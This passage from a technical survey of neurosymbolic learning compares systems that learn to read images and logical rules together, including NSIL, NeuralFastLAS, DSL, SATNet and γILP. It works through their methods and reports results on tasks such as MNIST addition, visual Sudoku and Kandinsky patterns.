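Both measurements can mislead the search. A network can be confident and wrong, especially after training under a wrong program. NSIL's setting λ controls how much the network's confidence counts. A high false negative rate may also mean only that the network needs more training. Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, gave NeurASP the correct rule for MNIST addition and still trained it for three epochs to get above 90% accuracy. With digits, it is easy to distinguish a slow start from a false negative rate of 95. With harder images, NSIL could penalise a correct program because the network had not trained for long enough.

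### Why train on every allowed reading?

Suppose two images show a 1 and a 2, the label is 3, and the current program is addition. The network has barely trained, so the four allowed readings have almost the same probability:

| Reading | Probability | Share of the training signal if all readings count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0.012 | 30% |
| 1 and 2 (correct) | 0.010 | 25% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.009 | 22.5% |
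| 3 and 0 | 0.009 | 22.5% |

Meta_Abd trains only on the highest-scoring reading, which can turn the small lead of 0 and 3 into a lasting mistake. If all four readings count, 0 and 3 gets 30% of the training signal and the correct reading gets 25%, so the next few examples can still reverse their order.

Averaging delays the commitment, but the network can still commit to a wrong label. Nearly all of Gao and Jiang's models, which also averaged, settled on some wrong labels. Rader and Russo found similar instability when they tested NeurASP on photographs of playing cards. The network had to learn 52 cards from only the total value of four cards at a time, and an average total was consistent with 40,130 readings of the cards. It identified 86% of the cards but got only 60% of the totals right, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Rader and Russo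 attribute the instability to the many poor solutions available, since the network can do well on an example by fitting any reading that gives the right total.

Averaging also can't separate concepts that the rules treat alike. In another of their tasks, the 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades were both worth six points. The system got 98% of two-card totals right but identified only 67% of the cards correctly.

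### Results on arithmetic

Cunnington and colleagues tested NSIL on Dai and Muggleton's cumulative addition task, where the label is the sum of a sequence of digits. NSIL read 98.4% of digits correctly, compared with 95.3% for Meta_Abd. On sequences of 100 images, its mean error was 3.96, compared with 6.59. NSIL misread two thirds fewer digits than Meta_Abd, but its mean error was only 40% lower, about as expected if mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

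NSIL did slightly better than even the version of Meta_Abd that started from ten labelled digits. This suggests that Meta_Abd had trouble with sums because it committed early to single readings, rather than because the labels held too little information.

Cunnington and colleagues ran two other arithmetic tasks, addition and Even9Plus, each using two images. Even9Plus needs a rule containing "not even", which Meta_Abd cannot learn. They ran both tasks with all the training data and again with 10% and 5% of it. They also ran ablations, each of which removed one difficulty from the experiment. In one, they gave the system the correct rules, and in another, they used a network that had already learned the concepts.

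When the rules are given, only NeurASP's training step remains. Rader and Russo measured 97% correct sums and 98% correct digits for this step on two-digit addition. NSIL's 98.4% on cumulative addition is about as good, so joint learning seems to lose little accuracy when it finds the right program, and its larger drawback is the risk of finding a wrong one.

Small training sets are less of a handicap on Even9Plus than one might expect. Once the rule is known, every label except 9 determines the second digit. Labels of 4 and 13, for example, both mean that it is a 4, while a label of 9 means that it is either 0 or 9. In ordinary addition, most sums do not determine either digit. If the full Even9Plus training set has 30,000 pairs, as is usual for MNIST addition, 5% of it still contains 1,500 images of second digits, almost all of which can be labelled using the correct rule.

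Aspis, Albinhassan and colleagues (2024), in *Embed2Rule Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Learning via Latent Space Weak-Labelling*, later tested NSIL on two tasks that it could not solve. One used Sudoku boards made of digit images, labelled only as valid or invalid, and the other was a card game where the label was the winner. None of the settings they tried worked, and more data did not help. Even a 4 × 4 board has more than four billion readings, of which only 288 are valid, so the label "invalid" rules out almost none of the possible readings. Many wrong programs can also produce both "valid" and "invalid", so the first step of the loop gives the search little to start from.

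### The cost of searching again and again

NSIL searches for rules again in every round, and each search takes longer when the designer allows more possible rules. On Even9Plus, NSIL took about eight minutes (475 seconds) to converge with the smallest rule space and about 16 hours (57,869 seconds) with the largest.

Part of this computation comes from the way rules combine. ILASP first writes out every rule the designer's limits permit. In a small example from D'Asaro, with one possible conclusion and two possible conditions, there are ten. FastLAS instead uses the examples to build a much smaller set of rules that is certain to contain an optimal program. In the same example, it kept one candidate. But FastLAS can still slow down sharply when more variables are permitted. On a task from D'Asaro whose solution needs two variables, it took 0.06 seconds with two permitted and 1.7 seconds with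 four, and had not finished after two minutes with five. FastLAS learned the same rule in every run that finished.

The penalties also make the search harder. If a program has to cover every example, a learner can start with a few and add another only when the current program fails on it. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) explains that this works less well with penalties, because the penalty for one uncovered example may be too small to justify an extra rule. The learner may then have to collect many similar examples before their combined penalty is large enough. NSIL can produce a great many examples. Two digits and 19 labels allow 1,900 statements about which pair should give which label, and three digits with totals from 0 to 27 allow 28,000.

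Step 2 has become much faster since NSIL appeared. The original NeurASP called the solver once for each of the 30,000 training pairs in MNIST addition. Rader and Russo noticed that the allowed readings depend only on the label, so 19 calls are enough. Making only those calls, and calculating the probabilities and gradients faster, cut training from about ten minutes to 27 seconds. For totals of four playing cards, training time fell from an estimated 100 days or more to 18 hours. NSIL would have to repeat the 19 calls whenever the program changed, but that is still few. The search in step 4 would be no faster.

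### Choosing the program last

NeuralFastLAS, a system by Charalambous and colleagues, uses the methods of FastLAS to build a small set of candidate rules, trains the network on all of them together, and then searches once for the final program.

To build the set, it lists every possible reading of each example and keeps the rules that could explain at least one label. It removes any rule that some example contradicts under every reading. Charalambous and colleagues prove that the remaining set still contains a shortest correct program. The designer helps keep the set small by marking relations such as addition as symmetric, so that a + b and b + a count as one rule. The designer also restricts how one relation can pass its result to another.

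During training, the system keeps a probability for each candidate rule and adjusts these probabilities together with the network. An explanation of a label now consists of a reading and a rule, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. If the current probability of "a + b + c" is 0.2 and that of the reading 2, 3, 1 is 0.1, this explanation contributes 0.02 to the probability of the label 6. Training raises the total probability of all explanations of the label, so rules and readings that jointly produce it gain probability together.

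The process can start with an untrained network partly because the frequencies of the labels carry information about the rule. Three digits can produce the label 13 in 75 ways under a + b + c but only 24 under a × b + c. If all combinations of digits are equally likely, the correct rule, a + b + c, gives this common label a probability of 7.5% and the wrong one 2.4%. When digits are evenly distributed, no rule can match the label frequencies better, on average, than the rule that generated them. NSIL does not use this information when it chooses its first program, because it checks only whether each label is possible.

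The count can't separate a × b + c from a × c + b, because both rules produce each label with the same frequency. Telling them apart depends on the network learning which image shows which digit. In Charalambous and colleagues' plot of rule probabilities for a run on a × b + c, the correct rule became more probable than similar rules like a × c + b within the first quarter of the first epoch.

After training, the system chooses the program H that minimises

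```
|E| × |H|  +  sum over all examples of  −log P(best reading that H allows)
```

where |E| is the number of examples and |H| the length of the program. An extra literal is worth its cost only if it makes the best allowed reading about 2.7 times as probable on the average example. Unlike in Meta_Abd, the preference for short programs remains equally strong however much data there is.

Charalambous and colleagues also prove that the final search returns a correct program if the network is almost perfect. With only ten examples and a program of three literals, the network would have to give the true reading a probability within about one in ten trillion of 1. No realistic network meets this standard, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

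The experiments compared three systems on formulas with three digits and on Even9Plus. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs and the average training time.

| System | a + b + c | a × b + c | a × b × c | Even9Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta_Abd | 33.0%, 245 min | 93.8%, 32 min | 94.5%, 53 min | not possible |
| NSIL | 8.0%, 18 min | 86.4%, 47 min | 96.2%, 25 min | 79.9%, 14 min |
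| NeuralFastLAS | 96.3%, 0.8 min | 96.5%, 1.7 min | 96.8%, 7.2 min | 97.7%, 0.3 min |

NSIL's 8.0% accuracy on a + b + c is hardly better than the 7.5% it would get by answering 13 every time. Charalambous and colleagues trace the failure to NSIL's first step. Many formulas can produce every total from 0 to 27, including a × a + b. If NSIL starts with that one, the label 27 has to mean that the first image is a 5 and the second a 2, although all three images are nines. The network then trains on false digits. Averaging over readings doesn't help much, because every reading comes from the wrong program, and the corrective examples evidently did not fix the problem.

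This seems to conflict with NSIL's good result on cumulative addition. The results probably differ because the earlier task mixed sequences of two to five images and required one program for all of them, which leaves fewer wrong programs that can produce every label. NSIL's success still depends heavily on which alternative programs the designer allows.

NSIL's other averages probably include a few runs that failed completely. On a × b + c, the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, which would result if nine of ten runs got about 95% of the answers right and the tenth got 9%. Meta_Abd's results on a + b + c ranged from 2.6% to 82%. NeuralFastLAS's results varied by less than one point on every task. It read 98.8% of digits correctly on a + b + c. At that rate, all three digits are read correctly 96.4% of the time, so misread images account for nearly all of its remaining errors.

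Meta_Abd and NSIL timed out when subtraction, powers and integer division were added to the rule space. NeuralFastLAS took 10.5 minutes for a × b + c, and its accuracy remained above 96%. NSIL also timed out on a larger version of Even9Plus, which took NeuralFastLAS 3.3 minutes.

NeuralFastLAS is fast but has the same restrictions as the original FastLAS. Its rules can't be recursive, so it can learn to add three digits but not a sequence of arbitrary length. Each rule must also define something the labels show directly, so it can't invent predicates such as the "drop two items" relation that Metagol used. NSIL can switch to ILASP, which learns recursive rules and the choice rules needed for NSIL's Hitting Set experiment. NeuralFastLAS also has to list the possible readings of the images in advance. There are 1,000 for three digits but more than seven million for four playing cards, and none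 of its tests used more than three images per example.

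## Can the rules be learned by gradient descent instead of search?

Even NeuralFastLAS needs a list of candidate rules before training and a search for the final program afterwards. Other systems skip both steps by replacing the program with numbers that gradient descent adjusts along with the network. These numbers can be the entries of a table, the coefficients of logical clauses, or weights that blend several possible programs.

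### A table with adjustable entries

Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL), a system by Daniele and colleagues, represents the reasoning function for digit addition as a ten-by-ten lookup table, with rows for the first image's symbols and columns for the second's. Each cell contains 19 adjustable weights, one for each possible sum, so the table has 1,900 weights in total. A softmax function converts each cell's weights into confidences, which are positive and add up to 1, and the cell outputs the sum with the highest confidence.

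The network likewise assigns ten confidences to an image, and DSL picks the symbol with the highest one. To predict a sum, DSL picks a symbol for each image, goes to the cell for those two symbols and picks that cell's output. Daniele and colleagues use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for the method of picking.

Picking an option is a discrete step with no useful gradient, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the pick unchanged. The confidence of the picked option does change smoothly, so DSL trains that instead. If it falls below the confidence of another option, the pick changes. During training, the policy also picks a random option with a set probability, so that DSL sometimes tries symbols and sums that do not yet have the highest confidence. At test time, it always picks the option with the highest confidence.

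DSL also needs a confidence for the answer as a whole. Daniele and colleagues treat an answer as correct if every pick behind it is correct, and they use the smallest of the confidences involved:

```
t  =  min( t_image1, t_image2, t_cell )
```

This is how Gödel logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, interprets the word "and". The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on whether the answer matches the task label:

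```
L  =  −log(t)        if the answer is correct
L  =  −log(1 − t)    if the answer is wrong
```

Training thus raises the confidence of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones.

### Why only the least confident choice changes

The three confidences affect the loss only through t. By the chain rule, the gradient for each of them is the product of two factors:

```
dL/dt_i  =  dL/dt  ×  dt/dt_i

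dL/dt    =  −1/t  if the answer is correct,   1/(1 − t)  if it is wrong
dt/dt_i  =  1     if t_i is the smallest,     0          otherwise
```

The second factor is 0 for every confidence except the smallest, because raising a confidence from 0.90 to 0.91 doesn't change the minimum if another is 0.60. Each training example therefore changes either how the network reads one of the images or what one cell of the table contains.

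Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, the label is 8, and the symbols happen to have the same names as the digits. The table below compares a correct prediction with one from earlier in training, when 11 was still the cell's top-ranked output.

| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 3, confidence 0.9 | 3, confidence 0.9 |
| Second image | 5, confidence 0.6 | 5, confidence 0.6 |
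| Cell for 3 and 5 | 8, confidence 0.7 | 11, confidence 0.3 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Gradient | −1.67, for the second image | +1.43, for the cell |
| Effect of a training step | raises the confidence that the second image is a 5 | lowers the confidence that 3 and 5 give 11 |

After the wrong prediction, the update lowers the confidence in 11 and slightly raises it for all 18 other sums in the cell, with larger gains for those that already had higher confidence. It does not single out 8, the correct label. DSL therefore finds the contents of a cell by trial and error, which is why the random picks matter.

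The least confident choice may be correct. If the network misreads the first image with a confidence of 0.9 and reads the second correctly with 0.6, and the answer is wrong, training lowers the confidence in the correct reading. Two misread digits can also produce the right sum, and training then strengthens one of the errors. Like the other methods, DSL relies on further examples to undo such updates.

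If all options start out about equally likely, each symbol has a confidence of about 0.10 and each sum about 0.05. The sum in the table cell is then the least confident choice, so the first updates mostly change the table. Once a cell has settled on a sum, updates mostly change the network.

### Gradient descent as a kind of search

Many search programs also change one choice at a time. Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, proved that gradient descent matches this kind of search exactly for logical formulas whose "and" is a minimum and whose "or" is a maximum. They represent true variables as positive numbers and false ones as negative numbers, and "not" reverses the sign.

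If A is 0.4 and B is 0.3, then in the formula "(A or B) and not B", the part "A or B" has the value 0.4 and "not B" has the value −0.3. The whole formula has the value −0.3, so it is false. Only B affects that value, and gradient steps lower B until it becomes negative, which makes the formula true. In general, each step changes a single variable, and if the formula is false, that variable belongs to one of the clauses that make it false. Older search programs for logic puzzles, such as GSAT, also work this way.

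These search programs can get stuck in local optima, and Daniele and van Krieken identify the same weakness as the main limit of gradient descent on such formulas. To address it, they add random noise to the variables at each step, as does *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025). The proof covers fixed formulas rather than DSL, where the table also changes, but DSL has the same minimum and the same one-at-a-time updates. So although DSL uses gradient descent, it also searches for its rules, through small local changes that the gradient selects.

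### Addition without the rule for addition

Daniele and colleagues compared DSL on MNIST addition with three systems that start with the correct rule. They averaged DSL's results over ten runs. Each total time in the table is the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs.

| System | Rule | Correct sums | Time per epoch | Epochs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | given | 97.2% | 367 s | 1 | 367 s |
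| NeurASP | given | 97.3% | 109 s | 1 | 109 s |
| DeepStochLog | given | 97.9% | 25 s | 2 | 51 s |
| DSL | learned | 98.8% | 0.95 s | 50 | 48 s |
| DSL, two networks and 20 symbols | learned | 97.9% | 0.99 s | 200 | 198 s |

All 100 cells of the learned table were correct once Daniele and colleagues had matched its arbitrary symbols to digits. A network that read 99.4% of single digits correctly would reach the 98.8% accuracy on sums, so misread images can explain all the remaining errors.

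In the harder version of the task, shown in the last row of the table, each image position had its own network, so a 3 on the left could have a different symbol from a 3 on the right. Each network also had 20 symbols available instead of ten. DSL learned to leave the extra symbols unused, so it needs only an upper limit on the number of symbols.

DSL's lead over the systems with given rules doesn't show that learning the rule improves accuracy, because DSL trained for 50 epochs, compared with one or two for the others, and Daniele and colleagues used an automatic tool to tune its settings for each experiment. DSL's epochs are short because it looks up one cell per example instead of adding up all the readings that fit the label, but it needs many more of them. Its total time is about the same as DeepStochLog's and longer than the 27 seconds taken by Rader and Russo's faster version of NeurASP.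 Still, it is a strong result that DSL learned the rule in about the time that other systems needed with the rule supplied.

### What a table cannot express

A table needs a separate cell for every combination of inputs, so three digits need 1,000 cells and ten digits need ten billion. The 3,000 sequences that Dai and Muggleton used to train Meta_Abd would cover at most 3% of the 100,000 cells for sums of five digits.

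The cells also share no information. If a 7 followed by an 8 never appears in training, the cell for that pair is never updated, and its content remains arbitrary even if the other 99 cells are correct. Evans and Grefenstette's rule learner handled missing pairs because its rules applied to all numbers. DSL's table for addition contains 100 separate facts, and a person has to recognise that together they define addition.

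Daniele and colleagues tested DSL on a larger table by adding a third image, a handwritten letter from A to D that stood for plus, minus, times or divided by. The table had 400 cells, and by their count there were 81⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill it. DSL gave the right answer 92.2% of the time, but only after 9,000 epochs, or about two hours. Training took more than 150 times as long as it did with 100 cells, although each cell also had about four times as many possible outputs.

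Cunnington and colleagues criticise DSL on these grounds. They point out that a lookup table only maps symbols to outputs, whereas the answer set programs that NSIL learns are more expressive and can generalise beyond the training task. DSL has a partial reply in its recurrent version, which applies a small table again and again:

```
state(k)  =  table[ symbol(image k), state(k − 1) ]
```

Daniele and colleagues tested DSL on visual parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of handwritten zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Ordinary neural networks have trouble generalizing to long sequences on this task. DSL learns a starting state and a table of only four cells, which combines the current digit with the result so far. After 1,000 epochs of training on four-image sequences, it got 98.7% of 20-image sequences right. A single misread image reverses the answer, so this accuracy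 corresponds to about one misread image in 1,500.

The test cannot show whether a system tracks ones or zeros, because both sequence lengths, 4 and 20, are even. In a sequence of even length, the number of ones is odd exactly when the number of zeros is odd. A system that tracked zeros would therefore get every label right at both lengths, but every label wrong on sequences of five images. Daniele and colleagues report that DSL learned the correct table, but the table that tracks zeros was equally consistent with the training labels.

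DSL used the same idea to add numbers with several digits. One table gives the next digit of the sum, and another gives a hidden state with two values, which DSL learned to use as the carry. Each table has 200 cells, however long the numbers are, while a single table for two-digit numbers would need 10,000. To make training work, the researchers started with single digits and later moved on to two-digit numbers. The learned tables were again correct, so only misread digits caused errors on longer numbers.

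This version learns a function that works for inputs of any length, but the designer decides that the system processes the digits in order and passes a two-valued state from one step to the next. DSL is thus given the way to combine operations and learns the operations themselves. Daniele and colleagues describe Meta_Abd as the reverse case, since it starts with basic operations such as "add" and learns how to combine them.

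### How SATNet's labels leaked

SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a network layer that learns logical clauses without needing a fixed table. One such clause is "cell 1 is not a 4, or cell 2 is not a 4". Given the values of some variables, the layer looks for values of the others that satisfy as many clauses as possible. It solves a continuous version of this problem, so gradients can reach both the clauses and a network that feeds into the layer.

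SATNet learned Sudoku without being told the rules. After training on 9,000 solved boards with the digits given as symbols, it completed 98.3% of new boards correctly. In visual Sudoku, where handwritten digits replace the symbols, it completed 63.2% correctly. This result seemed to show that gradient descent could learn to read digits and solve Sudoku at the same time, and the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference.

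In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found that SATNet's training had accidentally included concept labels. The loss compared all 81 cells of SATNet's output with the solved board, including the roughly 36 cells given in the puzzle. This is harmless with symbolic input, because SATNet copies the given cells to its output and they are always correct. With images, SATNet copies the network's prediction for each given digit, and the loss compares that prediction with the true digit, so the network was trained directly on labelled digits.

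When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy stayed at 97.6% on symbolic Sudoku but fell to 0% on visual Sudoku in all ten runs. The network never learned to read digits better than chance. Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten runs failed completely. In the other two, SATNet solved no boards until the network had learned to classify digits, so the two parts learned one after the other.

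They then tried a far easier task. The input was an image of a single digit, and the system had to switch on the one of ten output variables assigned to that digit, without being told the assignments. When the digit network and SATNet had the same learning rate, accuracy averaged 19.9%, and nine of ten runs were no better than chance. An ordinary network with two extra layers in place of SATNet averaged 72.1%. Making the digit network learn 100 times more slowly than SATNet raised accuracy to 96.3%, and further tuning raised it to 99.1%. One likely reason is that the digit network gets no useful training signal until SATNet has learned something. None of these settings worked on visual Sudoku. Chang and colleagues conclude that making every part of a system differentiable does not ensure that gradient descent will train it successfully.

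### Repairing SATNet with clusters

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, got visual Sudoku to work without the leaked labels by having the system sort the images before it learned any rules. Their method has four steps:

1. InfoGAN, a network that finds patterns in unlabelled images, sorts the digits into nine clusters. About 95% of images end up in the cluster for their digit.
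2. A smaller network learns to assign images to the same clusters.
3. With this network frozen, SATNet trains on the cluster numbers while an additional loss works out which cluster corresponds to which digit in the labels.
4. The system fixes this matching, and then SATNet and the network train together in the usual way.

Step 3 is possible because swapping all the 4s with all the 7s does not change the rules of Sudoku. SATNet can therefore start learning the rules before anyone knows which cluster contains the 4s. At the end of this step it got only 22.3% of cells right, compared with 11% by chance, but this was enough to find the correct matching.

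The full method solved 64.8% of boards, close to the 66.5% that Topan and colleagues measured for SATNet with leaked labels. They had also fixed a programming error and changed where the loss applied, which prevented most of the failed runs that Chang and colleagues saw. But the later steps failed when clustering accuracy fell below a sharp threshold of about 88%, and four of ten InfoGAN runs ended below it. The designer also has to specify the number of clusters.

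Daniele and colleagues object that this is no longer joint learning. Most of the perception function comes from the similarity between images rather than from the task labels. That works for handwritten digits, which form clear visual groups, but would help less with concepts whose examples look very different.

*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports solving 93.5% of boards on the same data without clustering. This is well above 74.8%, the chance of reading every given digit correctly, which SATNet's creators had considered the upper limit. That limit can be exceeded because, as Topan and colleagues had pointed out, a solver can sometimes correct a misread digit, for example if the same number appears twice in the same row. But the recurrent transformer is a neural network with no separate set of rules, so it does not produce a program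 that a person could inspect.

### Rules that training does not reach

SATNet could have failed because its layer cannot represent the right rules. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) separates the question of whether a system can represent the rules from whether training finds them. Its system handles simple if-then rules without negation or variables, such as "if A and B, then C". For any set of such rules, the paper gives a formula for weights that make the system derive exactly the right facts, as long as it doesn't run for too many steps. Each step adds a tiny amount to every fact's value, so false facts would eventually count as true. With these weights, the system made no errors in 2,000 tests on rule sets of up to 648 rules.

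When Mejri trained the same system by gradient descent, it learned very different weights. Its accuracy on unfamiliar cases could still be substantial, but the conditions in its learned rules did not match those in the true rules. These tests used symbolic input, so perception errors did not affect the results. A differentiable system that can represent the correct program can therefore give good answers after training without containing a readable version of that program.

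### Blending programs

Tang and Ellis aimed for readable programs. Their system has to learn 500 arithmetic formulas at once. The inputs to every formula are small photographs from the same ten classes, and each class stands for a number from 1 to 10. If a cat is 3, a dog is 5 and a frog is 6, then the formula "first plus second times third" gives 33 for cat, dog, frog and 23 for dog, frog, cat. The system receives only the photographs and the results.

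One way to learn rules by gradient descent is to represent a program as a list of lines. Each line applies an operation to the results of earlier lines, and the operation can be addition, subtraction, multiplication or copying a value. During training, a line can be a weighted mixture of these operations. If its inputs are 3 and 5 and it is 70% addition and 30% multiplication, its result is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 15 = 10.1. Small changes to the weights change the result smoothly, so gradient descent can move a line from addition towards multiplication.

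The difficulty is that training may stop at a mixture that fits the data fairly well but isn't a program. Tang and Ellis combine several techniques to prevent this:

- **Regularise:** halfway through training, they add a penalty for long programs.
- **Overparameterise:** they allow 30 lines, although three are enough for any of the formulas. The same formula can then appear in many different forms, which gives gradient descent more good solutions to find.
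- **Amortise:** a second network looks at symbols and results and predicts the program. All 500 tasks share this network, so what it learns from easy formulas helps with hard ones.

The system also samples operations according to their current weights instead of always using the full mixture, which helps it explore. The table shows how many formulas it recovered with and without these techniques.

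| Version | Formulas recovered, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 459 |
| Tree-shaped programs with fewer equivalent forms | 345 |
| No shared network for predicting programs | 136 |
| 10 lines instead of 30 | 58 |
| 3 lines instead of 30 | 56 |
| No random sampling | 8 |

The length penalty had a smaller effect on runs that were already going well. In one such run, it cut the average program length from 21.6 to 9.6 and raised the number of recovered formulas from 431 to 455. In another run, which had been failing, it raised the number from 4 to 412, but a third run still failed with the penalty.

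The 459 formulas come from the best of about three runs. In a separate test, only a third of runs with 500 tasks learned the right numbers for the images, compared with 10.5% of runs with a single task. Many tasks help because a wrong number for "cat" may fit one formula but is unlikely to fit hundreds. At a success rate of one third, at least one of three runs would succeed about 70% of the time.

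The labels are also more informative than in most of the other experiments. The loss is the squared distance from the correct result, so it penalizes small errors less than large ones, whereas DSL and Meta_Abd treat all wrong answers alike. This advantage depends on numerical labels. The system also had a million training examples for each formula.

Tang and Ellis expected gradient descent to work best in the near future because it can build on the methods of deep learning. But they consider it the main open question whether it is better than alternating between network and program, or than a purely symbolic search. NeuralFastLAS, which ends with a search, later learned single formulas reliably. It had easier images and fewer rules to choose from, so the comparison isn't direct, but the result suggests that search still helps when there is only one task to learn from. Tang and Ellis also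 use search when a trained system has to find a new formula. The network turns the photographs into numbers, and an ordinary search program then tries formulas, starting with the smallest.

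## Does it work beyond handwritten digits, when the concepts are not listed in advance?

In nearly all the experiments so far, each image showed one thing, and the designer listed the symbols it could stand for. DSL needs only an upper limit on the number of symbols, but it still receives one image per symbol. Photographs and videos aren't divided up like this, so a system has to work out which parts are objects, which of their properties and relations matter, and which rule connects them to the label. The rule also needs variables, because "there is a red object" has to hold no matter which object is red.

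In *pix2rule*, Cingillioglu and Russo (2021) trained one network to find objects, relations and rules together, then pruned its weights until the remaining ones could be read as rules. Several newer systems learn only part of this and are given the rest.

### Finding the objects

Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, gave their system, DeepObjectLog, the correct rules, so it only had to find and classify the objects. In one task, each picture contains up to three handwritten digits at unknown positions, and the only label is their sum. The network divides the picture among three slots, which compete for its regions. For each slot, it estimates the probability that the slot contains an object and the probability of each digit. DeepObjectLog then adds up the probabilities of all combinations that give the labelled sum, as in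 DeepProbLog. The system must also redraw the picture from its slots, which encourages it to detect zeros even though missing one wouldn't change the sum.

A label is consistent with more readings here than before. A sum of 3 has ten possible readings when the input is three separate digit images, and 25 when it is three slots that may each be empty.

Colamonaco and colleagues held back a quarter of the digit combinations for testing. DeepObjectLog got 94.3% of sums right on familiar combinations and 90.0% on new ones. A network with the same kind of slots but no program fell from 98.9% to 18.3%, and a system with the same program but no slots fell from 90.7% to 35.8%, so both the slots and the program were necessary. But on new combinations, DeepObjectLog identified every object correctly in only 65.5% of pictures. In at least 24% of the pictures, therefore, it got the sum right even though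 it got an object wrong or missed one.

The system also learned from pictures of playing cards labelled only with the type of poker hand. Given the rule for three of a kind, which it had not seen in training, it recognised 72% of these hands. It could do this without identifying each card's rank. A pair of queens has the same label as a pair of kings, so the network learns from the labels which cards have the same rank, but much less about what that rank is.

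### Learning rules from relations between images

γILP, the system of Gao and colleagues, learns the rules as well. In one type of task, the designer supplies facts about relations between images. For example, succ(a,b) means that the digit in image b comes right after the digit in image a, without naming either digit. The method has five steps:

1. A pre-trained encoder turns each image into a list of numbers.
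2. A clustering module sorts these lists into ten clusters and replaces each image with the centre of its cluster. The clusters serve as symbols.
3. The system fills the variables of a possible rule with clusters. For a positive example, it takes X from the example and usually picks the other variables at random. For a negative one, it swaps X for another image.
4. It looks up which of the possible conditions hold for these clusters, which gives a list of ones and zeros.
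5. A rule network learns to predict from this list whether the target relation holds.

Suppose the target is "even" and the rule may use three variables. The conditions can use succ, zero and even itself, which gives 11 possibilities. If X is a 4, Y a 2 and Z a 3, then even(Y), succ(Y,Z) and succ(Z,X) hold, and the other eight don't. If the system swaps the 4 for a 7, succ(Z,X) no longer holds and the example becomes negative. After many such examples, the network can arrive at

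```
even(X) :- even(Y), succ(Y,Z), succ(Z,X).
```

Each node of the rule network works roughly like the word "and". Its weights w are positive and add up to 1, and it computes

```
output  =  max(0, w1·a1 + ... + wn·an − d) / (1 − d)
```

where each a is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and d is a fixed threshold. If d is 0.5 and the three conditions for "even" have a weight of one third each, the output is 1 when all three hold, 0.33 when two hold, and 0 when only one does. A final node combines the results with a soft version of "or". After training, the system multiplies the weights through the layers and keeps the conditions whose total weight exceeds a threshold. The clusters and the rule network train together, so errors in the predictions can also move the cluster centres.

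Gao and colleagues kept only rules with a precision of 1, meaning that they never gave a false positive, and measured recall, the share of true cases that the rules found. Recall was also 1 for "predecessor", "odd", "even" and "less than". The system did not find complete rules for "divisible by three" and "divisible by five", which need four and six variables, although GPT-5 found both with the names of the relations hidden. One likely reason is the random choice in step 3. With ten equally common clusters, three random choices form the right chain of numbers about once in 1,000 attempts, and five do so about once in 100,000. On a version of the task with symbols in place of images, γILP learned this rule for "divisible by three", or fizz:

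```
fizz(X) :- succ(Z,Y), fizz(Y), succ(Z,X).
```

A number has only one successor, so X and Y are the same number, and the rule derives fizz(X) only from fizz(X).

The images have no labels, but the facts about them contain much of the information that labels would. Someone has to read both digits to write down succ(a,b), and a chain of such facts that starts from a known zero identifies every digit in the chain. The experiment therefore shows that γILP can form rules over clusters of images, but not that it can discover the relations.

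### Inventing predicates for pictures of shapes

Kandinsky patterns test whether a system can learn a rule when the relations are not supplied. Each pattern is a set of pictures of simple coloured shapes that follow a hidden rule, and the only labels show which pictures follow it. One rule in *Kandinsky Patterns* (2019) requires "4 red triangles and more yellow objects than circles". Patterns can also involve position, such as one in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) with five objects in a line, at least two of which share both shape and colour.

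γILP's three patterns don't involve position. "One-red" requires a red object and "one-triangle" a triangle. "Two-pair" requires two pairs of objects with the same shape, where one pair also shares its colour and the other doesn't. Finding the objects is easy here, because the system can cut out everything that isn't grey.

After clustering the objects, γILP gives each cluster its own variable and creates an unnamed predicate for each variable and each pair of variables. The predicate p(V,R), for instance, is true of a picture that contains an object from cluster V and one from cluster R. The rule network selects the predicates that help predict the label. To name them, the system shows a large language model sample objects from the clusters and asks what they have in common or how they are related.

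For two-pair, γILP learned two rules. One requires objects from two clusters of triangles, and the other requires objects from two clusters of circles. The language model described them as "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and "same shape (circle) with different colors", and γILP merged them into

```
positive :- same_shape_and_different_color(X,Y).
```

The merged rule is broader than what the network had learned, since it also applies to squares. It matches every positive picture but also some negative ones, because it omits half of the pattern, the pair with matching colours. That half is hard to express in γILP because the system records which clusters occur in a picture but not how often, so it cannot distinguish two red triangles from one.

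This is a weaker form of predicate invention than Metagol's. Metagol defined "drop two items" by a rule that used a supplied relation, so anyone could check what it meant. A predicate in γILP has only a set of example objects and a name from a language model. The network learned only that certain objects occur together, and the relation "same shape, different colour" first appears in the name.

| Method | Two-pair | One-red | One-triangle |
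|---|---|---|---|
| γILP with a vision transformer as encoder | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| γILP with a variational autoencoder | 64% | 77% | 77% |
| RIPPER on the vision transformer's clusters | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformer as a plain classifier | 63% | 80% | 90% |

RIPPER, an older rule learner whose rules contain no variables, matched γILP on the two easy patterns, so most of the success there comes from good clusters. On two-pair, RIPPER was nearly as accurate as γILP, but its rules only listed which clusters had to be present or absent, and Gao and colleagues could not interpret them.

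The accuracies are the best of ten runs, with 30 training and 30 test pictures. If ten people guessed by tossing a coin, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them got 63% or more right. So the 64% on two-pair means little, and even the 75% is modest evidence.

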